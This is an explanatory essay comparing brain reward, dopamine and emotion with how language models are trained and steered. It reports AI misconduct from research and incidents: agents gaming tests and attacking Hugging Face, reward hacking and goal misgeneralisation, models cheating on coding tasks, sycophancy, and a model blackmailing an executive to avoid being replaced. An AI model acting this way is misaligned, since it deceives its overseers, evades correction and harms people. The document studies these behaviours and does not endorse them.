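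## Reward in the brain and reward in training

OpenAI's main explanation for its agents' rule-breaking in July was that its models had been rewarded for similar behavior during training. Psychologists also call a drop of juice given to a thirsty monkey a reward. Karpathy's list pairs training by reward with the basal ganglia, where much of the brain's dopamine acts. This pairing has better evidence than most of the others on the list because it began with an equation that researchers could compare with recordings from single cells.

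### Dopamine and the expected drop of juice

From the 1980s onwards, the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in the midbrains of monkeys. In one task, a light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed. Early in training, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

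Cells that simply registered juice would have gone on responding to it. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that the cells signal a prediction error, the difference between how well things are going and how well the animal expected them to go. Their formula comes from temporal difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the 1980s, drawing on experiments with animals:

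error = reward + discount × next value − current value

The value of a moment is all the reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Suppose a monkey has begun to learn that a sound comes before the light. After the sound the value is 0.4, and when the light comes on it rises to 0.9. There is no juice yet, so the reward is 0. With a discount of 0.9, the error is

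0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.41

The error is positive, even though the monkey has received nothing, because its prospects have just improved. Learning then raises the value of the earlier moment by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is a tenth, the value after the sound rises from 0.4 to 0.441. After enough repetitions the value reaches 0.81, the error at the light is zero, and the burst has moved back to the sound.

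The formula also fits the firing at the time of the juice. For an untrained monkey, juice worth 1 gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey fully expects the juice, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the expected juice fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the drop in firing.

Learning from changes in value helps animals and machines learn from mistakes with delayed consequences. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn and reach a dead end only several steps later. If it has learned how promising each junction is, its estimate of value falls as soon as it takes the wrong turn, and it can learn from the mistake then.

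Recordings can't show that dopamine bursts cause learning. Better evidence comes from an experiment on an effect called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food will learn almost nothing about a sound later added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine cells when the expected reward arrived, and the rats did learn about the added cue. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe this result as confirming a central prediction of the theory.

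### Dopamine cells that don't fit

Even in the original recordings, only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine cells behaved this way. Later work has found cells that respond to movement, threat or novelty. The pattern from 1997 is clearest in cells that run from one part of the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia). Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance to reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but point out that it holds best in tasks simple enough for the basic algorithm to solve.

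Some exceptions need only a small change to the theory. In 2013, researchers reported that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, even though the prediction error should be close to zero. The formula can produce this ramp if value increases more and more steeply near the goal.

Learning without any reward is a more serious problem for the reward theory of dopamine. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was associated with food. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these cues as well as errors in predicting reward. If the result holds, dopamine signals surprise about what happens as well as about how good it is. The 2026 review suggests that researchers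 may substantially revise or abandon the reward theory. Costa is an author of both the review and this experiment, but the review also cites earlier experiments by other researchers that suggest a similar conclusion.

Schultz himself wrote in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) that the various dopamine signals "seem to defy a simple unifying concept". Dopamine signals are also varied in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine cell that send signals to separate compartments of the mushroom body, a centre for learning. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* compares this arrangement with the varied signals in mammals. Reward prediction errors explain the activity of many dopamine cells well, but brains seem to use several teaching signals at once, while the formula has only one.

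### What is innate and what is learned

The formula needs a number for the reward. In Schultz's experiments, juice was an obvious choice of reward. When a person blushes at the memory of an old mistake, it is much harder to say what the brain treats as reward or punishment, and what calculates it. Steven Byrnes's model of the brain is mainly an attempt to answer these questions. He sets it out in a series of online essays, which he revised in January 2026, and describes the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

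Byrnes puts more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume in the learning subsystem. In his view, these parts produce useless output early in life and become useful only through learning. Genes determine their learning rules and overall wiring, but not learned content such as what a face looks like or how to reach for a cup. In the steering subsystem, genes specify particular reactions, such as disliking a bitter taste or being attracted to food when the stomach is empty. This subsystem also changes, as when hunger varies from hour to hour or puberty brings new drives, but these changes don't require learning about the world.

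A squirrel's cortex and a person's may learn in much the same way and still produce very different animals, because the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards things like other people's approval. Unlike Hawkins, Byrnes thinks that all human motives, including compassion and the wish for justice, come directly or indirectly from such innate rewards.

The model explains why mammals have two visual systems. The visual cortex learns to recognise objects, while the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, detects a few important patterns from birth. Mice, for example, run from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Evolution could hardly have built this reaction through the visual cortex, because genes can't specify in advance which cortical cells will represent birds. But the superior colliculus can't detect many things in human life,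 such as debt or a bad review. Innate circuits can respond to these only if something connects them to what the cortex has learned.

### Why the word "spider" can make someone flinch

Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors he calls Thought Assessors. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, uses the example of a spider to explain them in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

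A child flinches when something small and dark skitters towards them. Nobody has to teach the child this, because an innate circuit responds to that kind of movement. Certain cells in the hypothalamus are active during a flinch, and a group of cells in the amygdala learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens, using signals from all over the cortex. Each time the child flinches, the connections from cortical cells that were active just beforehand get stronger. As the child learns what spiders are, the cells that represent spiders become good predictors of flinching.

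The same cortical cells are active when someone mentions spiders. If a friend says "there's a spider on your back" years later, the predictor fires and the steering subsystem reacts much as it would to a real spider, even though the person has never heard that sentence with a spider present. The predictor generalises because its input is the concept of a spider, whereas the innate circuit receives only crude information about shape and movement.

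People hear the word "spider" far more often than they meet one, so a predictor that learned only from real flinches should come to ignore the word. To some extent it does, since most talk about spiders makes nobody flinch. In Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem can also accept a prediction without checking it, in which case the prediction counts as the outcome and nothing corrects it. This could explain why some fears last for years without confirmation, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory is compatible with both fears that fade and fears that persist.

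Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands of these predictors, mostly in and around the striatum. One estimates whether a thought is good or bad overall, and the others predict particular reactions, such as crying, goosebumps or the taste of salt. An experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported in 2013 shows why one overall estimate might not be enough. Rats learned to turn away from a lever whose appearance meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats a strong need for salt, which they had never felt before. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, before they could have discovered that salt now tasted good. If their brains had stored only "this lever is bad", they would have turned away again. A separate prediction of salt, combined with the body's new need, could explain the change, but the rats could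 also have remembered which outcome followed the lever and worked out its new value.

### How evolution could encode a wish for respect

Marblestone recalled that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel in an earlier interview that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Most people care about their standing with others, and what this involves depends on concepts that no gene could contain. For example, Marblestone said he would feel ashamed if he misdescribed Yann LeCun's theory on the podcast and LeCun heard it, although humans evolved long before podcasts or LeCun existed.

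According to Byrnes, evolution only had to supply an innate shame response and some rough signs that trigger it, perhaps in other people's faces and voices, without encoding the concept itself. A predictor then learns which of a person's concepts tend to come before the response. For a scientist in 2026, these might include an annoyed colleague, and for a hunter ten thousand years ago, a contemptuous elder. The same few circuits could work for both.

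In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone cites laughter as one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Young animals play at fighting and need a way to show that an attack isn't serious. Byrnes proposes a circuit that triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as in tickling. Researchers have found circuits for this kind of laughter in rats. A baby laughs at peekaboo, and as the child grows, a predictor of laughter could learn to recognize more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, including jokes.

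This is a plausible answer to half of Sutskever's question, because it explains how an old response can become attached to an idea that evolution could not have anticipated. It doesn't identify the rough signs that set off shame or pride in the first place, which would have to be specific enough for the predictor to learn about social standing and not, say, about loud voices. Marblestone asks which primitive signals a concept like friendliness would need, and says that Byrnes's hypotheses are not yet fully worked out in biological terms. Byrnes treats reverse-engineering human social instincts as a research programme still to be done.

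Songbirds provide good evidence for a related part of the theory, that rewards can depend on something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine cells signal whether each note was closer than usual to the remembered song or further from it. Singing to a potential mate suppresses these error signals. The reward signal therefore depends on a learned memory and the social situation rather than on an external reward such as juice.

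### Marblestone's case for the reward function

Marblestone thinks AI researchers have neglected this part of the brain. In Asterisk, he divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that developers have largely mastered the first two. They usually choose training signals that are mathematically simple, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may have built many complicated ones, which train different areas of the brain and switch on at different ages. He suspects this is an important reason people learn so much from so little experience.

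The argument offers an answer to Patel's objection that the human genome is too small to hold a pretrained network, because a reward rule takes up very little space. Patel compared such a rule to a line of computer code, and the genome might contain a thousand such lines. A bigger cortex also needs few extra instructions, just as the code for an eight-layer transformer is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one.

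A 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, which Marblestone cites, illustrates how a simple innate signal could reduce the amount of data a learner needs. The model starts with a detector for moving objects that make other objects move. In an infant's surroundings, the object causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector provides examples of hands without anyone labelling them. Once the system recognises hands, it can use them as a training signal for learning where people are looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing.

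The interview's subtitle places the brain's "secret sauce" in its reward functions, "not its architecture", but Marblestone called this idea a hunch and also described a possible difference in how the cortex predicts. A language model predicts the next token from the earlier ones, while any area of the cortex might be able to fill in any missing part of its input from the rest. If this is why people need so little data, better rewards alone wouldn't let AI systems learn from as little. Researchers could compare the two explanations by training one network with a sequence of brain-like signals and an otherwise identical network with a single simple signal, then measuring how much data each needs.

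### Cell types in the hypothalamus and cortex

If genes specify hundreds of reactions in the steering subsystem, that subsystem should contain many kinds of cell. Marblestone reasons that an innate circuit needs particular cells to connect without learning, and that the proteins on cells' surfaces determine which ones connect. The learning subsystem can repeat a few kinds of cell, because experience adjusts the connections afterwards.

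Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that this pattern appears in the atlases of the whole mouse brain that several teams published in 2023. The atlases sort cells by which genes are active in them and contain thousands of types. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum have most of the neurons but largely repeat the same types, with modest local variations. Deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest diversity of types. The number of types rises slowly with the number of neurons in the learning regions and steeply in the steering regions.

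The pattern looks solid, and it surprised many researchers. The neuroscientist Richard Masland had estimated that the cortex alone might contain as many as 1,000 cell types. But the preprint's interpretation has not been peer reviewed, and it is not independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing. They also thank Marblestone for helpful conversations.

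A large number of cell types is also better evidence for innate circuits than for innate rewards. Swallowing, one of the preprint's examples, requires the brainstem to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while keeping food out of the airway. Such a circuit might need several special kinds of cell and contribute nothing to the reward function. Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence about motives. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching or nausea, and electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus has made human patients feel shame.

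### What neuroscientists dispute

Byrnes's model combines findings from other people's experiments. Marblestone, who admires it, told Patel that it is "very speculative" and that a scientist would struggle to say what the next experiment should be. In Asterisk he calls it "far from validated in its details" and compares testing it without a better map of the brain to a fishing expedition. A researcher would have to find a predictor, identify the innate signal that trains it, and show that changing the signal changes what the predictor learns. No one has listed these pairs of predictors and signals, and there might be a thousand of them.

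The most basic dispute is whether the cortex starts without content. According to Byrnes, the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and many others who build computer models of learning would mostly agree that it does. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker would probably disagree, because they think natural selection gave the cortex specialised modules for tasks such as detecting cheats. Other researchers describe evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives the cortex useful abilities from birth.

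Newborns look at face-like patterns. This might be because the cortex has an innate face module, but Byrnes attributes it to the brainstem, which directs a baby's eyes towards faces so that the cortex can learn about them. Researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations from behaviour alone, and also need to know which circuit is responsible.

The boundary is also somewhat flexible. Byrnes accepts that when a connection from the cortex to the brainstem does something specific, assigning it to one side or the other can be a little arbitrary. Chen and Macosko add the pallidum, part of the basal ganglia, to the steering subsystem. Such adjustments are normal for a young theory, but if its supporters can always reassign a circuit that doesn't fit, the division predicts less than it seems to.

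### Three training signals for language models

Developers train language models with signals that resemble different parts of this picture. In pretraining, the signal is the next-token loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

The loss is about 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if it gave 0.5. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss. The loss is a prediction error, but it measures how unexpected the next token was, not whether it was good or bad. In Byrnes's model, its counterpart is the cortex learning to predict sights and sounds, rather than reward. A dopamine burst also carries a single value to many cells, whereas the training program calculates a separate correction for every weight.

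Developers can then train a model on people's preferences. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. The difference between the scores gives the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73 per cent. The developers then use the reward model to score new answers, and adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations and comparisons, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

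A reward model is the closest thing in AI to one of Byrnes's predictors. It learns to predict another system's judgements and can apply what it has learned to answers that nobody has judged. On Byrnes's account, innate circuits in the brain can keep correcting the predictor throughout life, whereas a reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements. If the reward model favours long or flattering answers, the language model will learn to produce them until someone notices.

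For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check, as DeepSeek did in training R1. The check is more like an innate reward, such as the taste of sugar, because it follows a fixed rule. The method also resembles the dopamine formula in rewarding results that are better than expected, since DeepSeek scored each attempt against the average for a group of attempts at the same problem.

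DeepSeek's method differs from dopamine-based learning in how it assigns credit. If a model makes a mistake near the start of a solution, discovers it 1,000 tokens later and finishes with the right answer, the method makes every token of that attempt more likely, including the mistake. An animal that learned in the way Schultz and colleagues describe would get a negative error when its prospects fell and a positive one when they recovered. Some methods for training language models, including the one OpenAI used in 2022, do train a network to estimate value along the way, so Marblestone made too sweeping a claim when he told Patel it was "kind of crazy" that language models do so well without such estimates. But training on the final result alone has worked much better than the comparison with dopamine would suggest.

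### When the rewards stop

A monkey will gradually stop reaching for a lever that no longer produces juice. A language model in ordinary use gets no reward for polite or correct answers, but it keeps giving them because its weights no longer change. So users can't assume that a model will lose a bad habit once it is no longer rewarded.

Another difference is that language models get most of their behaviour from imitation. Byrnes points out that if DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero always received a reward of zero, it would keep making random moves forever. A language model with no reward training at all can still write a persuasive letter or play a determined detective, because it learned from people who did such things on purpose. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and thinks nothing in biology resembles it. A child who watches a juggler learns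 what juggling looks like, but still has to practise and usually needs some motivation to do so.

AI rewards also come from developers, whereas evolution tested human drives over a very long time, in whole animals that had to eat, sleep and get along with one another. A company can write a new reward in an afternoon for something no animal evolved to want, such as a higher bank balance. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align partly because its objectives are much simpler than the brain's many opposing drives. This is speculation, and their discussion of addiction and obesity shows that a complicated reward function can go wrong too.

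### Why Byrnes sets language models aside

Because of these differences, Byrnes describes language models as "officially off-topic" for his series. He is writing about a possible future AI that would learn continuously, plan with a model of the world and get its motives from a reward function. He expects developers to reward it for curiosity, which it may need to learn at all, and for doing whatever they want done. He argues that they could leave out the drives behind compassion without making it less capable, and cites as evidence people who understand ethics and can carry out elaborate plans but aren't moved by other people's suffering.

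Byrnes thinks that imitation gives today's models some common sense about instructions. A coding agent asked to remove the memory leaks from a program will seldom delete the whole program, because people don't respond to such requests that way. An agent trained only to bring the number of leaks to zero would have no reason to avoid deleting the program. He also thinks imitation limits what language models can work out beyond what people already know, so he expects developers to turn eventually to something more like a brain. He estimates that a superintelligent version is 5 to 25 years away, but says it could arrive earlier or later than that. Marblestone accepts that if large language models turn out to be enough, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

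The separation becomes less clear as developers do more reward training, because more of a model's behaviour then comes from what earned a reward and less from what people would have written. Byrnes argues that a clever solution the designers hadn't thought of is not different in principle from a loophole in how they defined success, so a system rewarded for finding such solutions will also find loopholes. OpenAI's account of the agent that took over a computer to change the time on a post fits this argument. GPT-6 Astra's results in research-level mathematics also make the limit he puts on imitation look weaker in subjects where a program can check the answers.

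Today's agents still begin by imitating people and don't learn in ordinary use, so only part of his analysis applies to them, mainly the part about badly chosen rewards. Much more of it would apply to an agent that kept learning from rewards while it worked.

### Reward and the goal a system acquires

A reward function scores behaviour during learning, and the goal a system acquires is what it then works towards. The two can differ even when the reward is exactly what the designers wanted, because reward changes the connections or weights that led to an action without putting a description of the reward function into the system.

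Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to get out of debt. The hypothalamus cannot represent debt, so the goal grew out of innate rewards, perhaps through relief from worry or the respect of others, combined with years of learning about money. Yet many people would refuse a pill that gave them the same relief but left the debt unpaid, because they have learned to care about getting out of debt itself.

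Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the same kind of gap in an artificial agent in 2022. They trained it to play a video game called CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward function was correct and the agent was still good at avoiding obstacles, but it had learned to go to the end of the level. The experiment can't show whether the agent had a real goal or just a habit of running right. Either way, someone who knew only the reward function would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

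Chen and Macosko describe a different problem in a boat-racing game, where an agent went round in circles collecting power-ups because this scored more points than finishing the race. The agent did what the reward favoured, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. They could fix this by changing the score. Fixing the agent that ran past the coin would require changing the training levels so that the coin was not always at the end.

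A system can also acquire a goal that closely resembles its reward. In July, OpenAI's agents tried very hard to pass tests that were not part of their training. If reward had taught them to seek high scores, they kept seeking them when there was no reward. To find out what a model has learned to pursue, researchers have to separate things that always occurred together in training, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

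## Emotion, valuation and their counterparts in language models

A person working towards a goal needs some sense of whether things are going well. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes just above the eyes and near the midline, seem to lose much of this sense. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described one such patient, whom he called Elliot, in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a good job until surgeons removed a brain tumour along with some damaged frontal tissue. Afterwards he still scored very well on intelligence tests and had a good memory, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort papers by date or by size. He lost his job and put all his savings into a venture that failed, and he talked about these misfortunes as calmly as if they had happened to somebody else.

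Standard tests of executive function can miss this problem. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) notes that many patients with this damage do extremely well on the Wisconsin card-sorting test. The best language models now match people on that test, but a high score doesn't rule out Elliot's kind of trouble.

### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

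Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis (*soma* is Greek for body). When people consider an option, he proposes, the brain brings back an emotional reaction, such as a tightening of the stomach, that it has learned to associate with similar outcomes. A bad feeling works as an alarm and a good one as an incentive, so people can drop some options without comparing every consequence. The signal can be unconscious, and it doesn't have to go through the body each time, because the brain can reproduce the effect of a bodily state through what Damasio calls an "as-if" loop. On this account, Elliot could list his options and their consequences, but no option felt worse to him than the others.

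Damasio's group developed the Iowa Gambling Task to measure the problem. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, but some cards also carry a loss that the player can't predict:

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Total losses per 10 cards | $1,250 | $250 |
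| Net result per 10 cards | −$250 | +$250 |

In an experiment published in 1997, Bechara and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, in the five seconds before each choice. Healthy players began to prefer the good decks, and to respond more strongly before choosing from the bad ones, while they still couldn't say which decks were good. On average, they reported a hunch at about the 50th card and could explain the decks at about the 80th. The patients responded after wins and losses but not before choosing from the bad decks. They kept returning to those decks, and several did so even after working out that they were bad.

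The claim about healthy players depends on how the researchers questioned them. They had interrupted the game to ask players to say all they knew about it and how they felt about it, and a player with only a tentative idea might not have mentioned it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with 20 students who answered the original questions and 20 who filled in a much more detailed questionnaire. The questionnaire asked students to rate each deck and to estimate how much it paid, how often it lost and how large the losses were. From these estimates, the researchers calculated what each student should expect from a card:

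expected result = win − (number of losses in 10 cards / 10) × average loss

A student who thinks that a deck pays $100 on every card but takes back an average of $250 on five cards out of ten should expect 100 − 0.5 × 250 = −$25 per card, which is correct for the bad decks. When first questioned, after 20 cards, most students already knew which decks had given them the best results so far. Those who chose well could nearly always give estimates that justified the choice, so Maia and McClelland saw no need to assume that an unconscious signal had guided them.

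Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, not about what players consciously know. Knowledge alone can't explain why patients who had identified the bad decks kept choosing them. Maia and McClelland (2005) offered a different explanation. The cards come in a fixed order that makes the $100 decks look better at first. Players then have to give up a preference that used to pay, and damage to this part of the brain makes that difficult. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove the early advantage, the patients did about as well as healthy players. If missing somatic markers caused the patients' trouble, they should have done badly in this version too.

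*Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes another version of the Iowa Gambling Task, in which the losses came immediately and the rewards later. Patients still chose badly, which counts against the idea that they simply can't resist a reward. But the researchers designed that version to test sensitivity to reward and punishment, so it doesn't settle the question about the early cards. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* mentions similar results after damage to the amygdala, the striatum and a different area of the prefrontal cortex, so a poor score doesn't point to one part of the brain.

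Maia and McClelland accept that none of this proves the hypothesis wrong. There is good evidence that these patients make bad decisions despite knowing better, but much weaker evidence that a missing bodily signal is the reason. This difference matters for AI because a system without a body can't have bodily signals, but it could have some other internal estimate of how good an option is.

### Sutskever's man with the socks

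In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever recalled a case much like Elliot's. He had read about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what the counterpart of emotion in machine learning would be, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing".

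A value function is a running estimate of how well things will turn out, like the values in the dopamine formula. Sutskever thinks teenagers can learn to drive in about ten hours because they have such an estimate. They can tell immediately how badly they are driving and don't need a teacher to score every attempt. He also suggests that evolution built emotions into the human value function, and that emotions still work in a world very different from the one they evolved in because they are fairly simple.

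*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much the case shows. The injury may have damaged the man's thinking as well as his emotions, and may have left some emotions intact. The same doubts apply to the patients in the gambling task, who still reacted to wins and losses.

Sutskever's comparison also combines two uses of a value function. It can guide learning during training, and it can help a system choose between options or abandon a bad plan while it acts. Sutskever mostly discusses training, and says that anything developers can do with a value function they can also do without one, "just more slowly". But the man with the socks had trouble acting. If he is a guide to AI, we should expect an agent with no sense of how well it is doing to hesitate over trivial choices, persist with hopeless plans or repeat its mistakes.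 Sutskever describes a coding model that repeats its mistakes. It fixes a bug by introducing another, then fixes the new bug by bringing back the first.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. Karpathy says coding agents began to work in December 2025, only weeks after the interview. Companies publish little about their training methods, so some may have added value functions, but the agents of 2026 don't behave much like Elliot. One of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up its run as hopeless, so it could evidently estimate its prospects and act on the estimate. The others were wrong to persist, but they did so because they held a false belief about the scorer, not because they couldn't choose.

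The research agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, which handled the engineering but not the science, fit Elliot's pattern more closely. They may have failed at the science because they were poor at judging which results were worth pursuing, or just because they knew too little about the field.

Either a language model can work for hours without a value function, or training has already given it something that does a similar job. Patel suggested in the interview that pretraining might supply this implicitly, and Sutskever agreed that this was possible but not obvious.

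### Finding emotion directions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic have since found internal activity in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that behaves a little like a running judgement of how things are going (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write stories about a character who felt that way, 12 on each of 100 topics. The model could not use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, speech and circumstances.

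The researchers then ran the model on these stories and recorded its activity, mostly at a layer about two thirds of the way through. The activity at each token is a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all 1,200 stories for an emotion, and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

direction for "desperate" = average activity for "desperate" − average activity for all emotions

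The subtraction removes whatever the stories share regardless of emotion. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues. The result is a direction, and they can measure how strongly the model's activity points along it when the model processes any other text.

The directions respond to what a situation means, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" direction is more active when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000, although the user sounds equally cheerful. The directions also differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, and this ordering correlates with people's ratings at 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a much simpler analysis of the words might show the same thing.

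The "desperate" direction resembles a value function when the model works on a task. In one exercise, the model had to write a program that met an unrealistic time limit. Activity along the direction rose as its attempts failed and fell when a workaround passed the tests. In a long coding session, the same direction became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget and still had work to do. But the study doesn't test whether this activity predicts the chance of success, as a value function should. The direction could simply reflect that a person in this position would feel desperate.

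### Steering with emotions

To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, the researchers used activation steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activity while it works:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

The steering strength is a fraction of the activity's usual size. Suppose the activity consists of only two numbers, 60 and 80, which give it a length of 100, and the "desperate" direction lies along the first number. If 100 is also the usual length, a strength of 0.05 adds 5 to the first number, giving 65 and 80, while a strength of −0.05 gives 55 and 80. The model then continues from the altered activity. The instructions stay the same, so a consistent change in behaviour must come from the steering.

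In a test of preferences, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously evenly matched with another would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". These effects needed strong steering, at 0.5.

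Much weaker steering changed what the model did in a test of blackmail. The model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised too often that this was a test. In one version of the scenario, they steered at a strength of 0.05 towards or away from two emotions:

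| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at lower strengths but reduced it again at higher ones. At high strength, Alex told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

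The same two directions affected cheating on seven programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. Raising the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5 to about 70 per cent. Raising "calm" over the same range lowered it from about 65 to about 10 per cent. In one example, the model cheated after being steered towards "desperate", but its writing showed no sign of emotion. People who supervise a model therefore can't rely on an even tone in its reasoning trace as a sign that it isn't cheating.

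Steering Claude towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made it more likely to give in to users who were wrong. For example, one user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally disagrees politely and suggests ways to test the idea, but when steered towards "loving", it encouraged the user to see the paintings as a gift. Steering away from these three emotions made Claude harsher.

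Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but steering may push the activity further than ordinary text would. The evidence from unsteered runs is weaker. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, "desperate" activity tended to be higher in the versions that led to more blackmail. The researchers also say that many other parts of the model must contribute to behaviour this complicated. They studied only one model, which Anthropic both developed and tested.

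Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They stress that these patterns don't imply that the model feels anything, and leave open whether a machine could. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

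### The comparison with psychopathy

A system that can represent people's feelings without sharing them can also be compared to a psychopath. The comparison relies on the distinction between cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person feels, and affective empathy, the tendency to be moved by it. The psychologist James Blair argued in 2005 that people with psychopathy have trouble mainly with affective empathy. In a 1997 study by Blair and colleagues, prisoners with psychopathy showed weaker skin responses than other prisoners to pictures of people in distress, but not to threatening pictures.

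Later work suggests that the capacity isn't always missing. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands touching or hurting each other. Areas that usually respond both to a person's own experiences and to other people's were less active than in healthy viewers. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference was much smaller.

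In 1991, Damasio and Jeffrey Saver described a patient with "acquired sociopathy" after ventromedial damage who still had normal knowledge of social situations. Damasio has since helped apply the distinction to machines. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore, Damasio and others argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognising and displaying emotion, and that machines with only these skills would tend to behave like sociopaths. They proposed building vulnerable machines that would have to maintain their own condition and could use this as a basis for responding to harm to others. Byrnes has a similar worry about AI that learns from reward but lacks the drives behind human compassion.

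The proposal is risky because a machine that has to look after itself has more reason to stop people from switching it off. In the blackmail test, Alex acted to prevent its own replacement. Vulnerability would help only if the machine's concern for others reliably outweighed its concern for itself, which doesn't always happen in people.

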